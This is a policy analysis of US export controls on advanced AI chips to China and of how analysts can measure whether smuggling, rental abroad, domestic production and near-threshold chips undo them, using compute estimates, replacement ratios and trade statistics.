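# Monitoring whether export controls on AI chips are being undermined by substitution

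## What the chip controls restrict and what they assume

The United States limits sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the memory those chips need, and the machines that make both. The current limits date from October 2022, and two administrations have since tightened and loosened them several times. The stated aims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), are to preserve an American lead in advanced chips and computing and to slow China's development of competitive ones, including for military use.

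An export control forbids sending an item to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. It works only while the buyer cannot easily replace the item. Replacing it from another source, lawfully or not, is called substitution, and most substitution happens out of public view. Knowing where to look for it requires some knowledge of what the rules cover and what must be true for them to work.

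### Chips, servers and memory

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, mostly the multiplications and additions that make up a neural network. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue here. Its competitor AMD sells similar ones, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026), and demand has exceeded supply.

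Data centre operators usually buy AI chips already installed in servers, computers that typically hold eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, storage and networking. They link thousands of these servers together. The controls cover both restricted chips and the servers that contain them.

Manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in layers and place it right beside the processor. For every word a large model produces, the chip has to move huge quantities of numbers from memory to the processor, so a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time. Most AI chips cannot run large models well without HBM, which is why the United States controls it separately.

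### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it issue rules without first asking for public comment. According to the GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), an audit for Congress, BIS used this authority in 2022 to begin enforcing the first chip rules before the comment period ended, so that buyers could not stockpile.

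BIS keeps a list of controlled items. Each entry gives a technical description and the destinations that require a licence. If the item and the destination both match, the seller must apply for a licence before exporting the item, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a country. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to items that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Without this rule, the controls would miss most of Nvidia's output, which comes from factories in Taiwan.

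An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, depending on the review policy. According to the law firm Fenwick, an application reviewed under a "presumption of denial" is almost certain to be refused, while one reviewed "case-by-case" has a real chance. An applicant seeking to export AI chips must state the total computing power of the shipment and attach a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. The government therefore has a usable record of how much computing power it has approved, but no such record for smuggled chips or chips made in Chinese factories.

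### Measuring a chip's computing power

The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The control entry for AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints in full, defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Datasheet figures normally include that doubling, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input.

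For Nvidia's H100, the chip that most analysts use as a yardstick, the datasheet rate is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the H100 runs half as fast, so the result is the same (989.5 × 16). Where different bit lengths give different values, the rules use the highest one. Manufacturers often advertise a rate twice as high, which applies only to "sparse" calculations that skip zeros, but the rules use the dense rate.

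A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the main control. The rules also use performance density, to stop sellers from avoiding the control by offering many small chips that each stay under the TPP limit. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the main control if its density is at least 5.92, which at that TPP means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. A second tier covers data-centre chips somewhat below these levels.

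To add up different chips, researchers use a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the number of H100s with the same computing power. Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,832 gives a reasonable approximation. The values below for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl.

| Chip or legal limit | TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|
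| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Threshold of the main control | 4,800 | 0.30 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 1.31 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 1.33 |

The unit is convenient, but it leaves out memory. The H200 counts the same as the H100, although its memory is much faster (4.8 terabytes per second against about 3.35). The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet its memory is also faster than the H100's. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run trained models, so for that work an H20 is worth considerably more than 0.15 of an H100.

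### What the United States restricts in December 2026

Under Executive Order 14434, recent US government documents write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where others write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, are therefore advanced AI chips.

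Sellers need a licence to send any chip under the control entry to China (including Hong Kong) or Macau, or to supply companies headquartered there, wherever those companies operate. Most applications face a presumption of denial. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has instead allowed case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, if the TPP is below 21,000, the memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and the exporter meets a list of conditions. The November rule added a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) and a control on large-scale rental of chips to Chinese companies.

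Exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China requires a licence if the memory delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This rule covers memory that a buyer could attach to its own chip. HBM already inside a finished AI chip falls under the chip rules instead.

**Chipmaking equipment.** The controls cover extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and some deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology. They also cover tools for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory. Japan and the Netherlands have aligned some of their rules with these controls, but much equipment remains on sale. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict immersion deep ultraviolet machines and the servicing of machines already in China, and the Dutch government opposes it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government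 Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

**Named companies.** The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence for a much wider range of American goods, including Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. Listed companies can still receive goods under licence. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Listing a company does not automatically cover its subsidiaries. A 2025 rule would extend the controls to affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until 10 January 2027. This gap matters little for AI chips, because the chip rules apply to the whole of China. It matters more for chipmaking equipment, which unlisted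 firms can often still buy.

### The assumptions behind the rules

One can infer the assumptions behind these rules from what would have to be true for the rules to work, though none of the rules lists them.

| Assumption | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| No comparable supply exists elsewhere in quantity | Domestic production |
| Exported chips stay where the exporter declared | Smuggling |
| Controlling a chip's location controls its use | Rental abroad |
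| The performance threshold separates dangerous chips from harmless ones | Permitted chips just below the threshold |
| China would buy the chips if the rules allowed it | Refusal to buy, which replaces nothing but changes the meaning of sales figures |

**Domestic production.** The chip controls assume that China cannot make good AI chips in quantity. One good Chinese chip in a laboratory does not undermine the controls, but production of a million a year might. The memory and equipment controls exist largely to keep that number down, so the chip rules depend on those other controls working. Domestic and foreign supply are also hard to separate. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei used other design firms as intermediaries to have Ascend chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. BIS now requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless, for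 example, an approved designer vouches for its performance or it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

**Smuggling.** A licence decision rests on a declared buyer and address. After delivery, a dealer can resell a server or ship it onward, and the original exporter may not know. US law mostly holds exporters responsible for what they knew, which limits how much they have to find out, and BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed users inside China. The choice of the five high-risk countries is in effect an official admission that declared destinations are not reliable enough. ABC News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about smuggling into China at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026.

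**Rental abroad.** The early controls applied to the movement of goods, which renting does not involve. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The November 2026 rule covers such rentals only above a threshold. Morrison Foerster's law firm summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives this threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100e, in one data centre or a linked group of them.

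Chip designers can aim just below any numerical limit. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. When BIS rewrote the limits in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20.

Under the 2023 limits, a data-centre chip escaped control if its TPP was below 2,400 and its density below 3.2. The H20 fitted just within them, with a TPP of 2,368 spread over a large piece of silicon that keeps the density down. About seven H20s together match one H100 in TPP and have far more memory bandwidth. BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in 2025, then began granting licences a few months later. The January 2026 rule accepts only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a manufacturer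 cannot design a new chip to fall just under its TPP limit of 21,000.

**Willingness to buy.** Chinese companies may well want every American chip they can get, but Beijing has its own policy of self-reliance. In 2025 Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 just after Washington approved it, and they effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 as well.

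That claim turned out to be too strong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It then stopped shipping them, and Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why.

A drop like this has several possible explanations if Chinese demand is not taken for granted. If it is, the buyers have lost computing power and will look for it elsewhere. But Beijing may have told companies to stop buying, or Chinese chips may have become good enough to win the orders, which would be real substitution. The conditions on Nvidia's licences may also have limited its sales. They forbid sales to China that would delay American orders, and they cap shipments there at half the number of the same chip sold for use in the United States. Each explanation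 has different consequences for the controls. If Beijing is turning away chips that Washington would license, Huawei's extra sales result from Chinese policy, and it would be a mistake to count them as a failure of the American rules.

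## How to measure whether replacements undo a control

Measuring whether replacements are undoing an export control requires a count of all the computing power China can use, whatever its source, and an estimate of how much it would have had without the control. Sales figures alone are not enough to determine this.

### Counting China's compute

Analysts usually shorten "computing power" to "compute". For any date, China's stock is:

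compute = lawful imports + domestic output + smuggled chips + rented capacity − retired chips

Each term is in H100e. Imports, output and smuggling are totals accumulated over the years, but rented capacity is only what Chinese companies are renting on the date being measured, because contracts can end.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates four of the five terms.

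| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Rented capacity | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about the estimate for lawful imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nvidia's H20 makes up nearly half of that estimate, with about 1.5 million chips equivalent to only 224,000 H100e. The estimate for rented compute is the weakest, because it rests on partial evidence about data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, plus a multiplier to account for what hasn't been found. It also predates the November 2026 rental rule, which a House committee chairman praised in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce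 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Zakaria does not subtract retired chips from the total, but this probably matters little so far. Even if every A100 that China bought lawfully between 2020 and 2022 had failed, the total would drop by only about 2 percent.

Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, rather than counting chips. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts compared totals only after finishing. The match supports little more than the order of magnitude. Corvino concedes that this method involves more guesswork than counting chips, and that both estimates may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

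The terms also overlap. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as domestic output, but the research organisation Epoch AI cites a teardown that found it contains processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. An analyst who also lists those parts as smuggled counts them twice.

### The replacement ratio

The balance gives what China has. To judge a rule, one also needs to know how much it took away and how much of that came back:

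replacement ratio = compute regained because of the rule ÷ compute withheld

Compute withheld is the computing power of the restricted chips China would have bought without the rule, minus that of the restricted chips it still buys under licence. Compute regained is what all other routes supply under the rule, minus what they would have supplied without it. The ratio is compute regained divided by compute withheld, so China's net loss is compute withheld times (1 − ratio). At a ratio of 0 the rule has its full effect, and at 1 it has not reduced the amount of compute China gets.

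As an example with invented numbers, suppose Chinese companies would have bought 1,000,000 H100e of restricted chips in some year, but under the rule they get only 200,000, through licences. The rule has withheld 800,000. That year, Chinese factories make 500,000, smugglers bring in 150,000, and renting abroad supplies 50,000. If the factories would have made 300,000 without the rule, only 200,000 of their output counts as replacement. Compute regained is then 400,000, the ratio of compute regained to compute withheld is 0.5, and China ends the year 400,000 H100e short of what it would have had without the rule. Counting all the factory output would give 700,000 regained and a ratio of 0.88, which looks close to total failure.

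How much domestic output to subtract is disputed. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that defends the controls, argues that Xi Jinping's push for self-reliance predates them. The spending record supports this, as CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from another Washington think tank, puts public funding for the Chinese chip industry since 2014 at an estimated $150 billion. But the same article describes Chinese buyers as reluctant to take domestic chips before the controls, so subtracting all of Huawei's output would also be wrong.

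The other routes need different treatment:

- Smuggled chips need almost no subtraction, since few people smuggle what they can buy openly.
- Rental needs some. A Chinese company with customers in Southeast Asia would presumably have rented servers there anyway.
- Some lawful imports count as regained. Without the rules, hardly anyone would have bought the H20.

Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the controls, because nobody can observe it. One starting point is the market before the controls, when Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. An analyst could hold that share constant and let total demand grow. But Beijing might have favoured Huawei sooner than this estimate assumes, or Chinese companies might have spent less on AI if the controls had not alarmed them. Modelling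 several scenarios without the controls is therefore safer than relying on one.

The result also depends on which rules the analyst imagines removing. If only the chip rules were removed, Chinese companies would buy more from Nvidia, and Huawei would probably sell less than it does now. If the equipment rules were removed too, Chris Miller writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019, probably bought many more, and likely become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. If Miller is right, domestic output is now lower than it would be without either set of rules, and its contribution to the ratio is negative. A Huawei chip can therefore count as a replacement when one evaluates the chip rules, while Huawei's low total counts in favour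 of the equipment rules.

### How much smuggling changes the total

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. Legal imports and domestic production therefore supplied about 1.2 million H100e. To allow for undetected cases, Epoch AI ran a simulation based on known cases and seller counts. It gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100e and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

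For the median, the smuggled share is 660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000), or 35 percent. Epoch AI leaves out rented capacity, so the last column below adds ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million.

| Smuggled (H100e) | Total inside China | Smuggled share | Share with rentals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% | 12% |
| 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% | 23% |
| 1.6 million | 2.80 million | 57% | 42% |

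Smuggling ranges from a secondary source of chips in the first row to more than lawful imports and domestic output combined in the last. Most of this spread comes from not knowing what fraction of smuggling is discovered.

These percentages are shares of the compute China has, so they are not replacement ratios, which divide by the compute the rules withheld. If the rules withheld 1 million H100e through 2025, the median estimate of smuggling replaced 66 percent of it, or 22 percent if they withheld 3 million. The world's stock was about 20 million H100e, so the 3 million case assumes that Chinese buyers would have taken another 15 percent of it. The 1.2 million H100e from lawful and domestic sources includes about 220,000 H100e of H20s, which also count as replacements. Adding them to the median smuggling estimate raises the two ratios to 88 and 29 percent, before counting any rented chips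 or extra domestic chips.

### Why a rising domestic share can mislead

News coverage often measures substitution by Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market. The invented example below shows why this measure is flawed. Amounts are in thousands of H100e a year, all foreign chips are lawful, and the split in the later year's no-rule case stays at the earlier 90 to 10.

| Case | Foreign | Domestic | Total | Domestic share | Replacement ratio |
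|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| Later year, no rule | 2,250 | 250 | 2,500 | 10% | – |
| Later year, total shrinks | 300 | 300 | 600 | 50% | 0.03 |
| Later year, total grows slowly | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 50% | 0.21 |
| Later year, full replacement | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 50% | 1.00 |

The domestic share has risen from 10 to 50 percent in each of the last three rows. The control works almost perfectly in the first of these rows and has no effect on total compute in the last. The middle row is the easiest to misread, because China has more compute than before the rule and Chinese suppliers make six times as much. But China still has less than half the compute it would have had without the rule.

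Real figures are ambiguous in the same way. Chinese suppliers shipped 41 percent of the roughly 4 million AI cards that went to Chinese buyers in 2025, according to IDC market research data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Nvidia had 55 percent. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34 percent, or 678,000 cards, and Huawei alone reached 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Dividing 678,000 by 34 percent gives about 2 million cards for the half-year, the same pace as in 2025. Chinese suppliers were therefore gaining share in a market that was not growing, at least in the number of cards.

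Card counts are a poor measure, however, because cards differ in computing power. Nvidia's 678,000 cards would come to about 100,000 H100e if they were all H20s, but about 1.7 million if they were all B200s, a newer chip that the rules bar from China. IDC did not specify which products it had counted or whether they included the B200, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). Nvidia's share may therefore mix lawful and smuggled chips, which belong to different terms of the balance.

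### Obedience, compute, capability and cost

People who ask whether the controls "work" may be asking whether companies obey them, whether they reduce China's compute, whether they slow its AI or its military, or whether their benefits outweigh their harms. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

Companies can obey a rule that achieves little. Nvidia broke no law when it sold China about 116,000 H800s, each equal to an H100 in raw computing power. Smugglers can also break a rule on a large scale while China still gets far fewer chips than it would have bought without the rule. Official reviews have tended to focus on compliance. When senators asked for a study of the rules' effectiveness, the topics they named were cooperation between agencies, cooperation with allies and the effect on American business, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request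 GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. GAO's December 2024 review covers how Commerce wrote, enforced and explained the rules.

The same loss of compute does not always weaken AI by the same amount. In July 2025 Miller concluded that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they may have limited how widely Chinese companies could run them. DeepSeek, for example, restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model, presumably because it lacked chips. But Miller also cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run state-owned data centres. A control that mainly kept chips out of those data centres would reduce China's total compute but have little other effect. Military effects are even harder to infer from a national total, since a government can give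 its armed forces priority access to scarce chips.

Whether the controls are worth their cost is partly a commercial question. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that American chip companies need their Chinese revenue to pay for research. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* disputes the case for selling to China to keep its developers dependent on Nvidia's software. The answer also depends on forecasts of AI progress. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman for much tighter controls if AI is heading toward superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years might accept higher costs for a control with a replacement ratio of 0.5 than someone who expects a long plateau.

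The *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report separately on each control's effects on China's military, chip industry and AI, its effects on American companies' revenue, and whether supply from elsewhere has undermined it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Stanton's *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*. The bill does not prescribe a method for estimating what would have happened without a control, although measuring any of the listed effects requires such an estimate.

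### How BIS evaluates its own controls

BIS developed an evaluation framework to comply with a 2018 law on evidence-based policymaking. Coyne, writing as director of the bureau's Office of Technology Evaluation, describes the framework in *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*. Staff first record whether a control is unilateral or shared with other countries, and whether it aims to limit access or promote it. They then review the control, before or after it takes effect, and recommend that BIS implement it, revise it or leave it alone.

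In the review before implementation, staff ask who makes the key components, whether another technology could do the same job, and whether a supplier outside the United States could produce the item. They also project the control's effect on the adversary's production, market share and investment, and list likely evasion tactics. These projections could later be very useful for estimating what would have happened without the control, because they were made before anyone could adjust them to fit the outcome.

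The review after implementation covers much of the compute balance.

| Heading | What BIS examines | Term of the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Whether lawful trade ended, and how far the rule limited smuggling and shipments through third countries | Lawful imports, smuggled chips |
| Manufacturing | The adversary's production, supply chain and technical progress | Domestic output |
| Alternatives | Other technologies and suppliers | Any replacement route |

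Rented capacity has no heading of its own, although it is the largest term in ChinaTalk's estimate. Several of the questions, such as how much the American market share moved, compare conditions before and after the rule, not with what would have happened without the rule. BIS also uses the adversary's market share as an indicator of national security impact, which has the drawback described above.

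Coyne acknowledges some practical weaknesses, using cooling systems for quantum computers as an example. American exports to China in the nearest customs category fell 31.8 percent after exporters had to comply with a new control in November 2024. But that category covers parts for all refrigerators and freezers, so the fall may be unrelated to quantum computers, and Coyne also considers it too early to assess the control. The underlying problem is that customs codes and export control codes classify goods differently, which also affects the trade data on chips. Coyne proposes matching the two sets of codes more closely, making both easier for software to read, and improving information sharing between BIS and industry.

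### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

A control's replacement ratio can change a great deal over ten years, because the control may alter how fast China builds its own industry. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell expect the ratio to rise. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they call the controls "at best a short-term palliative", and in their later article on localization they argue that the controls have mainly sped up the adoption of Chinese chips and tools.

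CSIS attributes the switch to Chinese suppliers mainly to a change in customers' incentives. For decades Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. Once those companies feared losing their foreign supply, they had their own reason to switch and began to plan around what Chinese suppliers could deliver. As evidence, CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers held 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. It also cites Huawei's recovery after Washington cut the company off from American technology in 2019.

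This evidence is weaker than it looks. The tool figures are market shares, and the authors think the gains probably came from equipment for older kinds of chip. Huawei's recovery in AI chips relied heavily on about 2 million pieces of silicon that it obtained from TSMC through intermediaries, which is evidence of evasion more than of self-sufficiency.

Miller looks at output instead, and concludes that the equipment controls have kept China "a marginal producer of AI chips". Miller used the Commerce Secretary's testimony that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI now puts the figure at 800,000, many of them with foreign parts. The conclusion still holds when Huawei is compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei had only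 Chinese-made HBM.

Both sides may be right, because the chip rules send buyers to Huawei while the equipment rules limit how much Huawei can deliver. Miller has the better case for this decade, based on current production figures. Those figures cannot refute the CSIS claim, which is about the long run.

The most direct evidence for deciding between them would be output from an all-Chinese supply chain. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, so production in 2027 and 2028 will depend much more on Chinese factories and continued smuggling. The acceleration argument would look much stronger if compute from chips with Chinese processors and Chinese memory reached, say, a tenth of Nvidia's by 2028, while Miller's argument would look much stronger if it stayed near 1 percent.

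Analysts could also compare tools that the United States restricts with tools it does not. If Chinese suppliers gain share equally fast in both groups, subsidies are the more likely cause. But buyers of unrestricted tools could be hedging against future controls, so analysts would also need to check the timing of purchases. If the rules are driving purchases from Chinese suppliers, those purchases should jump after each new rule.

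Relaxing a control provides another test, since buyers who return to Nvidia once licences are available have not switched for good. Allowing H200 sales has been a poor test, because Beijing told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary".

Finally, CSIS cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, partly from components of older ASML machines. A prototype changes little by itself, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce such machines until after 2030. If China used one to make chips commercially, that would be strong evidence for the CSIS view, because without the controls SMIC could have bought the machines from ASML and China would have had much less reason to build its own.

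## What trade statistics can and cannot show

There is no official count of smuggled chips, but most of them cross at least one border with customs papers, and customs offices publish totals from these papers within weeks. Analysts therefore often start with trade statistics when looking for diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a place or user for which it had no licence. They can easily spot a sudden jump in trade on an unusual route, but it is much harder to work out which goods were shipped.

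### Customs codes and export filings

Nearly all countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, a shared list of codes. The first four digits of a code give a broad heading, and the first six give a narrower category that is the same in every country that uses the system. Each country can add digits of its own. The table lists the codes that matter most for AI hardware. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Nvidia uses the listed server and card codes for its own products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

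| Code | What it covers | AI hardware under it |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | AI chips mounted on cards |
| 8542.31 | Processor and controller chips | Bare AI chips |
| 8542.31.00.40 (US only) | GPUs and similar processors | Bare GPUs, since January 2024 |

None of these codes depends on TPP. Servers with H100s, servers with H20s and ordinary office servers can all be classified under 8471.50.

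Public data are often coarser still. Tom's Hardware could look up Taiwan's exports only by four-digit heading, and heading 8471 also includes laptops and tablets. It reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366 percent from a year earlier. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for the same month, up 1,390 percent. Both cite the same Taiwanese agency, so the figures probably differ because they cover different sets of codes.

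The American totals come from export filings, the electronic declarations that exporters submit for most shipments. A filing lists the goods, their value, the destination and the recipient. Coyne lists these filings among BIS's data sources, and BIS can compare them with its licence records, but they contain only what the exporter declared. Outsiders see only monthly totals by product code and country.

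### Comparing two countries' records

Each shipment should appear twice in official statistics, once as an export and once as an import. Economists call the paired figures mirror statistics, and they usually measure the mismatch with logarithms:

gap = log(exports reported by the sending country) − log(imports reported by the receiving country)

A gap of zero means the two records agree. A positive gap means some goods recorded as exports were not recorded as imports. A small gap is roughly the proportional difference between the two records, so 0.10 means reported exports exceed reported imports by about 10 percent.

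*Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2004), the classic test of the method, compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong for 1,663 products. Importers had a reason to lie to Chinese customs about heavily taxed goods, while exporters had no such reason in Hong Kong. Each extra percentage point of Chinese tax went with a gap between the two figures about 3 percent larger, a pattern that sloppy record-keeping alone would not produce.

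Fisman and Wei also found that, for a given tax rate on a product, the gap was larger when similar products carried a lower tax, which suggests that importers were declaring one product as another. In 1996, for example, within groups of similar furniture, the average gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed types than for the least taxed. After China made furniture taxes uniform in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3 percent.

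The size of a gap alone revealed little about evasion. For the average product the gap was negative, meaning that China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports, probably because Hong Kong passes on many goods from other countries. China is supposed to credit these goods to their country of origin, but its customs officers sometimes credited them to Hong Kong. The evidence of evasion was that the gap rose with the incentive to cheat.

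For chips, the incentive is reversed. The control applies on the exporting side, so a smuggler has more reason to lie to customs there than to Chinese customs. An analyst would therefore look for a negative gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Malaysia reports $100 million of server exports to China while China reports $400 million of server imports from Malaysia. The gap is log(100) − log(400), or −1.39. The analyst would then check whether the gap is more negative for servers than for laptops, and whether it widened after each new rule.

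A smuggler can defeat this test by giving both customs offices the same false description. The test is also useless for servers shipped openly from Taiwan to Malaysia. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, describes an October 2026 indictment over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user papers. Customs records for such a shipment can show the correct code, value and first destination, because the false information is about who will use the servers.

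### What BIS's charts show

BIS's own charts each use one country's records, so they are not mirror comparisons. Coyne presents three jumps, all after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. The fourth column below shows each change, recalculated from the dollar figures.

| Flow and code | Start | End | Change | Change printed by BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's imports from Vietnam, 8473.30 | $334 million (Nov 2023) | $658 million (Dec 2024) | +97.0% | +91.4% |
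| China's imports from Malaysia, 8471.50 | $33.6 million (Nov 2023) | $405 million (Dec 2024) | +1,105% | +1,105.4% |
| US exports to Malaysia, 8542.31.00.40 | $0.83 million (Jul 2024) | $19.7 million (Jan 2025) | +2,261% | +2,270% |

Rounding can explain the small mismatch in the last row, but not the one for Vietnam, where the printed percentage is inconsistent with the dollar amounts.

Coyne presents the two Malaysian charts alongside public reports that Chinese buyers get controlled GPUs through third countries. The charts are weak evidence of this because each percentage compares two single months, and the trade varies widely from month to month. Taiwan's GPU shipments to Malaysia, for example, more than tripled between February and March 2025, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*.

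Some of the hardware was probably lawful, too. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence throughout 2024, and H20 servers and cards fall under the same codes as banned ones. Factories had also moved. According to Coyne's Vietnam chart, manufacturers had expanded GPU production in Vietnam, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand. Tom's Hardware reports in an article on Taiwan's exports that companies assembled AI servers in China in the early 2020s, before the controls. A server that a Chinese buyer once got from a factory in China may now come from Malaysia and count as an import, so imports can rise even if China gets no more chips than before.

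China's method of recording origin also limits what its import statistics can show. If Chinese customs follows the rule that Fisman and Wei describe, a Taiwanese server that only passes through Malaysia should appear as an import from Taiwan. China's figure for imports from Malaysia would then mostly reflect goods made or assembled there, plus goods that customs officers wrongly recorded as Malaysian.

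C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the $405 million recorded under the code in December 2024 would buy roughly 13,000 chips. That would be a serious leak if it continued every month, but it is an upper limit because it assumes that all the money was spent on restricted chips.

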